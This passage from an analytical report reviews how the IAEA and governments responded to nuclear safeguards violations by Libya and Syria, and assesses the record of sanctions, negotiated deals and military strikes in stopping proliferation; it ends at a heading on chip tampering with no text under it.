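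Libya's account also had gaps. Libya had omitted its dealings with Khan before 1995, which inspectors learned about from members of his network in 2007. In late 2006 it showed inspectors plans on microfiche for a plant that could separate about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. Some of the microfiche boxes seemed to be missing, and Libya could not explain in detail how it had obtained the plans.

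Omissions like these had kept Iraq under suspicion for years. In September 2008 the IAEA reported that it could not fully reconstruct Libya's programme but that the issues were "no longer outstanding". It called many of Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a claim and no credible evidence against it. Inspectors could accept this uncertainty more easily than in Iraq because they had checked Libya's account against its suppliers' records and the important equipment had left the country. Washington's desire to count the case as a success also helped.

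### Why Libya gave up

During the 2004 American election campaign, Vice President Dick Cheney credited the war in Iraq with Libya's disarmament, pointing out that Libya's announcement came only days after Saddam Hussein's capture. The capture cannot have been the cause, because Libya had already revealed its bomb design by 12 December, the day before Saddam was captured. News of the capture made Gaddafi hesitate and ask for new assurances.

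The threat of invasion better explains the approach in March, when American forces were massed on Iraq's borders. Libya's foreign minister recalled that President George W. Bush had sent a warning in 2001 that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Libya did not. But Libya had made a similar offer in May 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade. And in the six months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya still refused to let anyone verify what it had.

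Sanctions explain the earlier offer. American companies had equipped Libya's oilfields, and by 1999 the head of the national oil company was complaining that his staff had to search junkyards for parts. Oil output in 2003 was about half its 1970s peak. Yet the economic pressure was easing by the time Libya gave in. Jentleson and Whytock put its oil revenue at less than $6 billion in 1998 and almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003. Libya also placed its largest order with Khan after the 1999 offer. Pauly thinks Gaddafi wanted a deal but placed the order as insurance because he did not trust the United States to honour it.

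The seizure of the *BBC China* fits the timing of Libya's confession best. Libya had resisted inspection since April, but it admitted foreign experts twelve days after learning that the parts were gone. It revealed the rest after hearing about the recording. Tobey gives intelligence much of the credit. He had reason to, since he had served on Bush's National Security Council staff and wrote his account for a CIA journal, but the sequence of events supports his view. The seizure cannot explain why Libya opened the talks.

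The last explanation is that Libya had little to lose. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) describes a programme that failed repeatedly for three decades. But that long record of failure does not explain why Libya made its decision in 2003, and its leaders may not have seen the programme as a failure. In Braut-Hegghammer's interviews for the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, some officials said the programme had not amounted to much, while Saif al-Islam and the programme's director thought they had been five years from a weapon, which she considers unrealistic.

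Most likely, Libya had wanted to trade the programme for sanctions relief since at least 1999 and kept buying equipment in case the trade fell through. The attacks of September 2001 and the war in Iraq made the programme more dangerous to keep and made Washington want the deal it had set aside in 1999. Gaddafi still hoped to get the deal without a full confession, until the ship and the recording made that impossible.

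### What Libya received

The United States ended its ban on travel to Libya in February 2004, began easing trade sanctions in April and lifted most of the rest in September. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and soon afterwards took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In October 2007 Libya won a seat on the UN Security Council.

Many of the officials Braut-Hegghammer met in 2005 and 2006 nevertheless felt "cheated and humiliated". The economic revival they had hoped for had not come, and they resented being treated as second-class members of international bodies. They also disliked the claim that they had acted out of fear of sharing Saddam Hussein's fate. Some of these interviews took place before the larger diplomatic rewards arrived. Libya had also sought a security guarantee during the talks but had not received one. Britain partly met this request in a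 joint letter of June 2006, in which the two countries promised not to use or threaten force against each other.

### The lesson others drew from 2011

In February 2011 an uprising began in eastern Libya, and Gaddafi sent troops to crush it. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces from March, and rebels killed him in October. According to Saif al-Islam, one of the hardest things for his father to weigh in 2003 was the risk that disarming would make it easier for Western governments to back a revolt.

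North Korea called the 2003 deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". In 2016 its state news agency said that the governments of Iraq and Libya had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would not follow Libya's path. When Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for North Korea in 2018, the North Korean government and a number of American analysts objected, according to the publisher's introduction to Tobey's *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2018).

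The evidence supports the usual explanation that NATO intervened because of the uprising. Pauly compared the memoirs of President Barack Obama's advisers and found that the 2003 bargain played almost no part in the decision. Only a few junior staff warned that bombing Libya might convince countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons.

But this does not answer the North Korean argument, which is about what disarmament made possible, not why NATO acted. A leader deciding whether to give up a bomb wants to know whether the promises made in return will survive a later crisis, and in Libya they lasted just over seven years. The deal hardly came up in Washington, which makes the precedent worse. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) lists Libya with Iraq, North Korea and the 2015 Iran agreement as cases in which the United States punished adversaries that had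 limited their nuclear programmes.

Keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi either. On Braut-Hegghammer's evidence, Libya would probably not have had a bomb by 2011, and it would have faced the uprising while still under American sanctions.

It is also doubtful how much the example changed any government's policy. North Korea had tested two nuclear devices before the first air strike on Libya, and in 2003 it was already using Iraq to make the same argument. Iran later accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2013 and 2015 despite Khamenei's warning. But it insisted on keeping its centrifuges, whereas Libya had handed over everything.

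## Security Council inaction and a late resolution: Syria

In September 2007 Israel destroyed an almost finished nuclear reactor in Syria. Libya had confessed, but President Bashar al-Assad's government kept denying the reactor's existence until he fell from power in December 2024. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The Board closed the case in September 2026, after Syria's new government had opened the sites.

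### The bombing and the visit of 2008

In early March 2007 Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was at a meeting of the IAEA's Board. They copied photographs from his computer, according to earlier accounts used in Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). The pictures showed the inside of a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush preferred to expose the project and apply diplomatic pressure. Olmert thought that would not be enough, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of 5 September.

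Neither government had told the IAEA about the building. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and Syria had its own reasons for staying silent. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Syria*, the Syrian government had dismantled the remains and buried the foundation by late October 2007. It later put up a new building on the site. The United States did not give the IAEA its evidence until April 2008, more than seven months after the bombing. Findlay records that Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, complained this made the agency "look like fools".

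In June 2008 Syria let an IAEA team led by Olli Heinonen, the agency's head of safeguards, enter every building still on the site. It would not show the team the debris or any documents supporting its claim that the destroyed building had been a missile factory. The team's samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, but the IAEA found that their composition did not fit this explanation. Syria turned down further visits, and Israel refused to share the evidence that had led it to attack.

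### How the IAEA recognised a reactor it had never seen

By the spring of 2011 inspectors had not been to Dair Alzour for almost three years. Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei in late 2009, had detailed American photographs of the building, but American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq. His staff therefore looked for other sources to check it against, including unclassified French satellite radar images, according to Hibbs (2011), in *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council*. In a report of 24 May the IAEA set out its case:

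- The building's features were comparable to those of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor like the one at Yongbyon.
- The site had cooling water from the Euphrates, an electricity supply and a low risk of earthquakes.
- The samples indicated a connection to nuclear work.
- The building could not have served as the missile factory Syria described.
- A photograph and satellite images indicated that Syria had disguised the building before the attack and hidden the remains afterwards.

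Some of this evidence was weak on its own, since many factories need water and electricity, but together it left few other explanations. The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared. Yousry Abushady, one of the agency's section heads, thought this impossible, but the safeguards department heard his objections and overruled him. Hibbs (2011) reports in *The IAEA and Syria* that the agency's experts were virtually certain and that its lawyers added "very likely" as a precaution.

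### The special inspection that nobody requested

The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, as it had in North Korea in 1993. Heinonen favoured one, several Western governments pressed for it, and Israel's ambassador criticised the agency for not requesting one. The Institute for Science and International Security called for a special inspection twice in late 2010.

ElBaradei refused because he saw "no obvious legal basis" for it. Findlay calls this odd reasoning, since the agency had ample evidence of undeclared work. ElBaradei also distrusted the governments concerned. They had not criticized the bombing, and he suspected they did not want to alienate Syria while trying to draw it away from Iran.

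Amano was more willing to confront Syria but was politically weak. He had narrowly won election despite opposition from many developing countries, and Hibbs thinks this is why he gave Syria about a year to explain itself. Iran was also a bigger problem at the time. According to a leaked American cable, an adviser to Gordon Brown, then Britain's prime minister, told Amano that he could not "slay too many dragons at once".

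The Secretariat also doubted that governments would back a special inspection. In 2008 inspectors had found more unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor in Damascus, and by February 2010 Syria was refusing a routine inspection there. Heinonen privately called the refusal "a golden ticket" and said he would have described it as non-compliance. At a briefing for Board members, however, the IAEA's legal adviser began to say "violation" and stopped himself. Heinonen wanted to see strong support for the routine inspection before he would believe that members would support a special one.

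Syria then cooperated on the smaller issue, the uranium used in experiments at the Damascus reactor, but kept Dair Alzour closed to inspectors. In April 2011 it let them into a plant at Homs that had processed the uranium, and the IAEA downgraded the matter to a routine safeguards issue.

Syria would almost certainly have refused a special inspection, but Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, argued that a refusal would have lent "much more substance" to the report to the Security Council. The Board could then have based its finding on the refusal, as it had with North Korea, and the words "very likely" would have mattered less. The risk was that Syria would threaten to leave the NPT, as North Korea had.

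### The vote and the Security Council

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against. In 2015 Findlay called it the most divisive vote on non-compliance in the IAEA's history.

In its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA based its finding of non-compliance on Syria's failure to declare the reactor and submit its design. It did not accuse Syria of hiding nuclear material, because nobody had found more than particles. It expressed "serious concern" about Syria's refusal to cooperate but did not treat that refusal as a separate breach.

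Members who would not support the resolution had objections besides the uncertainty about the reactor. The text mentioned concerns about "international peace and security", a phrase associated with Chapter VII, and some members thought this excessive for a building already in ruins. NATO was bombing Libya at the time, and France and Britain were seeking a Council resolution on Assad's violent suppression of protests. One ambassador told Hibbs that the nuclear resolution was "meant to further the goal of regime change". The United States considered making the finding without an immediate report to the Council, but dropped the idea when it learned that this would win over only one more country.

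Russia told the Board that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat". China's envoy, Wang Min, made the same argument in July, when an IAEA official briefed the Council in private. He told reporters, "We should not talk about something that does not exist" (RFE/RL). Britain's ambassador called the briefing "devastating", while Russia's envoy said he had not learned much from it. The Council took no action, and Dawn pointed out that Russia and China could veto any proposal.

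Russia and China had a reasonable argument against sanctions, since a destroyed reactor cannot make plutonium, but it was a poor reason not to demand answers. A reactor close to completion needs fuel, and nobody outside Syria had accounted for it. The Council could have ordered Syria to declare any fuel and admit inspectors without imposing any penalty. The fuel existed, and inspectors did not see it until 2026.

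### Thirteen years of refusal

Two weeks before the vote, Syria had promised Amano its full cooperation, but it then refused every request to return to Dair Alzour. The civil war gave it a better excuse for refusing, especially once the jihadist group Islamic State controlled the area. In 2013 the UN's security department advised the IAEA to postpone a check at the Damascus reactor. The next year Syria offered to receive the inspectors, knowing that the advice had not changed.

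The Director General's reports shrank to three pages a year. In September 2014 Russia proposed that the Board drop Syria from its agenda. China supported the proposal, but the countries that had voted to report Syria in 2011 opposed it, and it failed.

Assad made one concession. In March 2024 he received Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, in Damascus, and inspectors took samples that year at three places linked to the reactor. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025) reports that one of the three had many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into oxide. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) places the sampling at the bombed site itself, but Grossi's statement to the Board supports Shetty's version. Assad fell from power in December 2024, before the IAEA reported the results.

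### What the new government disclosed

In June 2025 Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised Grossi unrestricted access. Kroepke (2025) says in *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* that this covered four locations. Progress was slow, and in January 2026 Grossi was still stressing the importance of inspectors returning to the bombed site. On 17 July Syria wrote to the IAEA about another site, previously unknown to the agency, and invited it to inspect any nuclear material there.

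Syria's new government, like Romania's, reported its predecessor's secret, but it needed more prompting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a store of nuclear material known as Site 99. Israel had bombed its entrances soon after Assad's fall and threatened to bomb it again if the material stayed there. When American officials raised the matter, the Syrians said they had not known about the material. Israel later detected movements near the site and suspected that Syria was trying to reach the material. The United States asked Israel to hold back and brought in the IAEA, which reached an agreement with Syria around the time of the July letter. Stricker and Sharawi (2026), in *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, found it unclear whether Site 99 was one of the places the inspectors then visited. The timing still suggests that the threats and the American mediation hastened the disclosure.

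Grossi went to Syria in mid-August. He told reporters that his team had to "tear down walls" to reach the hidden material at the newly declared site outside Damascus (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, some of which the reactor would have turned into plutonium. According to Murphy (2026), *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 55 tonnes had already been made into fuel rods. Inspectors also saw a large store of graphite, which slows neutrons in this type of reactor.

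At Dair Alzour, excavators uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The IAEA established that Syria had made the fuel itself and linked another site to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

### The Board closes the case

Syria submitted the missing declarations, and on 9 September 2026 the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council the same day. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed the Syria resolution. It also commended Syria for its actions, according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026).

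Several questions remained open while the excavation continued. Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's role further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Britain told the Board it wanted to know where the uranium had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The purpose of the plutonium is also uncertain. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspections director, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and suggests that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea (quoted in Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*).

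Libya's most sensitive equipment left the country within months, but Syria is keeping its uranium, under IAEA cameras. Stricker and Sharawi object that Syria has no reactor that could use the material and that its government does not fully control the armed forces. Syria also has no Additional Protocol in force, although the EU (2026) and Britain urged it to accept one. The Board had found Syria in breach for failing to declare a reactor, and Syria had now declared it. Keeping the case open a little longer might have secured a Protocol, but it would have given the next government in this position less reason to come forward.

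### If Assad had stayed in power

If Assad had stayed in power, the case would probably still be open. The 2024 samples would have raised new questions, but to answer them truthfully he would have had to admit to seventeen years of lies, and the Council was not pressing him to do so. Inspectors would have had little chance of finding uranium behind a wall near Damascus without help from the government or foreign intelligence.

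The bombing destroyed the reactor but made the investigation harder. Amos Yadlin, then Israel's head of military intelligence, says the reactor was about two months from operating. A bomb was much further off, since Syria would have had to run the reactor, remove the fuel and separate the plutonium, and the IAEA has reported only plans for that last step. There was probably time to try Bush's approach and demand an inspection while the building was still standing, though Assad's later conduct suggests that he would have refused. A working reactor would also have been in territory that Islamic State later held. But the attack left the fuel untouched and gave Syria the chance to clear the site before inspectors arrived.

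The Board's finding did not change Assad's behaviour, but it kept the questions open until a government willing to answer them took power. Israeli threats and American mediation might have exposed the uranium anyway, but the finding gave Syria's new leaders, who wanted to restore the country's international standing, another reason to account for the reactor and its fuel. Their foreign ministry welcomed the Board's decision as "an important diplomatic and legal achievement".

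## Which responses changed behaviour

Bombing removed Syria's reactor but made the violation harder to investigate. Most other responses also had mixed results. Only Libya's disclosure deal and the disarmament of Iraq ended the violation, removed the means of making a bomb and gave inspectors the access they needed. Research on a larger set of countries suggests that the threat of sanctions deters some governments from starting a weapons programme, and that bombing has tended to delay programmes only modestly.

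### Four outcomes

A response to a violation can have four results:

- **The violation stops.** The state ends the breach, for example by declaring hidden uranium or answering the inspectors' questions.
- **Capability falls.** The state has less nuclear material or fewer working plants than before.
- **Inspectors regain access.** They can again check what they need to check.
- **Other states are deterred.** Governments elsewhere drop their plans for a bomb or never make any.

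The table applies these to the main responses. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially where a state complied in part.

| Response | Violation stopped | Capability reduced | Inspectors' access | Others deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: imposed disarmament, 1991–97 | Yes | Yes, almost entirely | Restored until 1998 | Not Iran, Libya or North Korea |
| Iraq: sanctions and air strikes, 1997–2002 | Already stopped | Little left to reduce | Lost | Unknown |
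| Iraq: threat of invasion, then war, 2002–03 | Already stopped | Little left to reduce | Restored for under four months | Perhaps Iran and Libya |
| North Korea: Agreed Framework, 1994–2002 | No | Growth in plutonium stopped | Partly restored | Unknown |
| North Korea: UN sanctions, since 2006 | No | No | No | Unknown |
| North Korea: fuel oil for a shutdown, 2007–09 | No | Slightly | Partly restored | Unknown |
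| Iran: suspension talks, 2003–05 | Partly | No | Widened until 2006 | Unknown |
| Iran: sanctions and the 2015 agreement, 2006–18 | Partly | Yes | Widened, 2016–21 | Unknown |
| Iran: renewed US sanctions, 2018–25 | No | No, it grew | Reduced | Unknown |
| Iran: bombing, 2025–26 | No | Yes, but uranium survives | Mostly lost | Unknown |
| Libya: disclosure deal, 2003–04 | Yes | Yes | Widened | Unknown |
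| Syria: bombing, 2007 | No | Yes, but uranium survived | One visit, then refused | Unknown |
| Syria: Board's finding, 2011 | Only under a new government | No | Almost none until 2025 | Unknown |

In both Iraq and Libya, foreign teams destroyed or shipped out the equipment, so neither government could easily restart its programme. This was true even though Iraq had lost a war and hid what it could, while Libya wanted to trade its programme away. North Korea and Iran kept their plants under the deals they signed, and restarted them when the deals broke down.

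Bombing reduced Syria's and Iran's nuclear capabilities, but both countries then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. Sanctions were least effective when the governments imposing them offered no realistic way to get them lifted. Such sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after 2006 or Iran's after 2018, and they did not persuade Iraq to readmit inspectors after 1998.

### How long the responses took

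In the next table, the clock starts when the IAEA or the public first had specific evidence of the violation.

| Case | First evidence | Board's finding | Binding Council action | First real limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June 1991 | Within a month | Already in force | Already imposed by bombing |
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | Under a year | 14 years | 2 years (freeze) |
| Iran, first finding | August 2002 | 3 years | 4 years | 14 months (suspension) |
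| Libya | December 2003 | Under 3 months | None | 5 weeks (equipment removed) |
| Syria | April 2008 | 3 years | None | Already imposed by bombing |
| Iran, second finding | 2019 | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years (bombing) |

The first limit came from a negotiated deal in North Korea, Iran and Libya, and from bombing in the other three cases. None came from a new Security Council order. The 2025 limit on Iran had little to do with the Board's finding, which concerned old, undeclared uranium.

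The formal process still had some effect. Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 largely to avoid being reported to the Security Council, although the actual report in 2006 did not lead to a suspension. The Council's orders also gave inspectors in Iraq the authority to remove what the bombing had missed.

### What the cases cannot settle

Apart from Romania, which needed no response, the Board has found only five countries in non-compliance. That is too few for firm conclusions, especially as governments used several responses at once. Iraq, for example, suffered bombing, a trade ban and intrusive inspections within one year. Changes of government also make it harder to tell what the responses achieved. Syria opened its sites after Assad fell, and Iran's concessions of 2013 followed an election as well as an oil embargo.

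Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given response. If Iran has no bomb in 2030, for example, supporters of the 2025 attack will credit the attack, but Iran might have stopped short of a bomb anyway.

Cases are also hard to compare because governments choose whom to punish. Kaplow (2015) argues that they look at which treaties a violator has joined to judge what it wants and whether punishment is likely to work. South Korea faced a mild response and cooperated, while North Korea faced heavy sanctions and did not. Comparing the two would make sanctions look harmful, but North Korea faced heavier sanctions because it was the harder case.

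### Why sanctions can work without appearing to

Most entries in the last column of the outcomes table are unknown because governments seldom announce a decision not to build a bomb. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for such decisions using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The study concluded that since the late 1970s sanctions have been ineffective at halting programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting.

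The date matters because in the 1970s Congress began requiring by law that states seeking a bomb be penalised, which made the threat believable. According to a profile of the author, Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

According to Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, the United States imposed sanctions on 22 programmes that were already running and succeeded in three cases, or 14 per cent. Matthew Fuhrmann reports these figures in *Roundtable XI-9*, a discussion of the book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019). He compares judging sanctions by this success rate to judging speed limits by the number of fines, which leaves out the drivers who slow down to avoid one.

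A small example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose ten governments each value a bomb at 10 and expect a 50 per cent chance of detection. Six trade heavily with the United States and would lose 40 under sanctions, so their expected loss is 20 and they never start. The other four would lose only 8, so their expected loss is 4 and they go ahead.

The United States catches all four governments and imposes sanctions. Three lose 8, as they expected, and continue because the loss is still less than 10. The fourth loses 15, more than it expected, and stops. Imposed sanctions have worked in one of the four cases, but sanctions and the threat of them have kept seven of the ten governments from getting a bomb.

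The fourth government represents the exceptions in Miller's data. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress passed its laws, so they had not expected to be sanctioned for them. Iraq and Iran faced sanctions from many countries at once, which did more damage than American sanctions alone. Nooruddin (2011) found a similar pattern in sanctions of all kinds, using a model that jointly estimates whether governments impose sanctions and whether those sanctions succeed. The unmeasured factors that lead governments to impose sanctions also make the sanctions more likely to fail.

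Critics in the discussion of Miller's book doubted that American sanctions deserve so much of the credit:

- Julia Macdonald pointed out that the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls in the same years. Miller answered that these controls applied to buyers everywhere, yet only countries firmly aligned with the United States stopped starting programmes altogether.
- Fuhrmann suggested that the NPT, in force since 1970, might explain part of the change. Miller's statistics do show a separate effect for joining the treaty. But Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was evidently not enough.
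- Jayita Sarkar listed cases in which Washington waived penalties, including for India and Pakistan, and argued that the laws did little in practice. Miller conceded the exceptions but replied that American pressure had ended the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

Macdonald also objected that the book mostly infers governments' fears from their actions. Miller accepted this and blamed a shortage of declassified documents. This gap matters because countries that depend on the United States often have its protection too, and an ally that hosts American troops has less need for nuclear weapons whether or not it fears sanctions.

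Even so, the IAEA's record reflects a selection effect. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya were willing to risk sanctions partly because they were all fairly independent of the United States, so their resistance is a poor guide to how a country with more to lose would react.

The same reasoning overstates what inspectors achieved in these cases. Miller's 2017 article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* found that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely than other countries to seek or acquire a bomb. They have more of the necessary skills, but foreign governments watch them more closely, and sanctions could cut off their fuel and equipment.

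### What bombing has achieved

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but not by much. Wartime attacks had less effect because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

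These targets are not a random sample either. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments are more likely to strike when they think the other state might use a bomb or behave aggressively in other ways. Such states may also be the most determined to rebuild.

In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, used this record to argue that an attack on Iran was unlikely, and unlikely to work. The first prediction proved wrong. On the second, they gave three reasons:

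- Iran had spread its programme over many sites, whereas Iraq and Syria had each concentrated theirs in one place.
- It might have secret plants that no attacker could target.
- It had the experts to rebuild without foreign help.

Spreading out its plants protected Iran less than expected, since the 2025 attacks wrecked the main ones. The warning about unknown sites has proved more accurate, because inspectors still cannot locate the Isfahan plant. It is too early to judge the third reason.

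In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with only a few facilities may find it too expensive to start again. A state that can already produce its own bomb material loses less time, and may decide it needs a bomb to prevent the next attack. Syria fits the first description, because nobody has reported a second reactor there. Iran fits the second, but by late 2026 there was no public evidence that it had decided to build a bomb.

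Commentators also disagree about the effect on other countries. Matthew Kroenig, a strategist quoted in The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, thinks the American attack will deter governments from starting nuclear programmes. CNAS's *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025) suggests it might instead push Iran towards a bomb, and points out that most countries that might seek one are American allies and partners. These countries have little reason to fear an American attack, so Kroenig's argument hardly applies to them.

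### Did the Osirak strike slow Iraq down?

The most disputed case predates all of the Board's findings. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Many American and Israeli officials later argued that without the raid Iraq would have had a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War.

That depends first on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates that differ enormously. The right-hand column shows how long the reactor would take at each rate to produce 8 kilograms, the IAEA's threshold for one bomb.

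| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

All of these assume that Iraq could have escaped detection, which Reiter thinks very unlikely. Making enough material for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have cut off the fuel.

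Reiter also argues that the raid strengthened Iraq's commitment to building a nuclear weapon. Saddam Hussein released the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar advised staying in the NPT, so inspectors kept checking declared sites while the weapons work took place elsewhere.

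Tamsett replies that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. With the reactor gone, it had to enrich uranium instead, which was slower and technically much harder. Reiter answers that the reactor would not have supplied a bomb anyway, and that Iraq had not solved other problems, such as how to compress the material with explosives.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of both arguments. She holds that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter, however, dates Saddam Hussein's order to build a bomb to December 1979. That date comes from a memoir by the Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza. A former inspector and co-author of Hamza's came to regard him as prone to exaggeration, so Braut-Hegghammer's account is probably safer to rely on.

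The evidence that the raid increased Iraq's effort is stronger than the evidence that it delayed a bomb by much. But the growth in staff and money does not reflect the raid alone, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran. Iraq was also somewhat further from a bomb in 1991 than Braut-Hegghammer's phrase "on the threshold" suggests, since Jafar himself had expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994. The raid's clearest harm was to inspection, because Iraq moved its work from a reactor full of foreign technicians to places the IAEA did not know about.

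### Does pressure need a reward?

In a 2019 essay for CNAS, Miller argued that a threat of sanctions deters only if the target believes it can avoid them by holding back. The same holds for a state that others have already caught, as Pauly argued about Iraq. Suppose that the state values its programme at *G*, that sanctions cost it *C*, and that other governments offer a reward worth *R* for giving the programme up. Let *q* be the chance that they keep their word, by lifting the sanctions and delivering the reward. Giving in is the better choice when

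*q* × (*C* + *R*) > *G*.

The chance of a broken promise therefore weakens sanctions as much as it weakens rewards. If *G* is 10, *C* is 8 and *R* is 6, the state gives in only if it thinks the promise is at least 72 per cent reliable. At 40 per cent, even doubling the sanctions would not be enough.

Iraq's leaders saw less point in cooperating once Washington had ruled out sanctions relief, and Iran broke the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement a year after the United States withdrew. In *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons*, a master's thesis on South Africa, Libya and Iraq, Alexander (2012) found that security assurances helped sanctions to work, while threats to overthrow the government and unrelated demands undermined them. Alexander predicted that the sanctions on Iran would fail unless American policy changed. Iran signed its interim deal in 2013,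 after Washington had accepted limited enrichment.

Pressure has sometimes worked without a reliable reward. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 without any promise of relief, and Iran halted its organised weapons work in 2003 for little in return. Fear was probably enough in both cases because the concessions were small. Iraq had no weapons to give up, and Iran kept its scientists and its enrichment plants.

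Making promises more reliable is difficult. The CNAS essay suggests giving Congress a chance to reject each deal, so that more politicians have a stake in it. Congress had that chance in 2015, but the next president still left the agreement. The proposal for faster relief, backed by government export credits, is more promising because the target would receive some of its reward before a new government could withdraw the rest.

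The opposing worry is that rewards encourage other governments to start programmes in order to trade them away. If the usual settlement is worth more than a programme costs, even a state with no interest in a bomb would profit. None of the countries in the outcomes table seems to have started for that reason. There is more evidence for a narrower worry, that states already bargaining will expand their programmes to get a better settlement. Iran, for example, built thousands of centrifuges and was eventually allowed to run more than it had proposed as a starting number in 2005.

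*The Right Tool for the Job*, a working paper by Petrovics, offers the broadest statistical case for inducements. It follows states with weapons programmes from 1945 to 2012 and records whether their enrichment and reprocessing facilities grew or shrank in the year after each policy. Facilities shrank in about 12 per cent of the years in which a state had a civil nuclear cooperation agreement, and in 5 per cent of the years without one. But governments tend to sign such agreements with countries they already trust, so good relations may explain part of the difference.

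Petrovics also concludes that coercion tends to backfire, but the paper's results support this only weakly. Nuclear sanctions had no significant effect in either direction after controlling for other factors. Military force was associated with expansion, but more strongly with reductions. The finding on explicit military threats is based on 26 observations. Petrovics also attributes Iran's return to nuclear work in 2005 to sanctions, although the first UN sanctions came at the end of 2006.

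In the discussion of Miller's book, Andrew Coe argues that rewards and sanctions work in the same way, by widening the gap between what a state gets for stopping and what it gets for carrying on. Coe thinks offers to France and Pakistan failed because both expected to receive the benefits whatever they did. Pakistan was right, because after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and gave it military aid while Pakistan went on building a bomb.

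## What the record implies for findings of chip tampering

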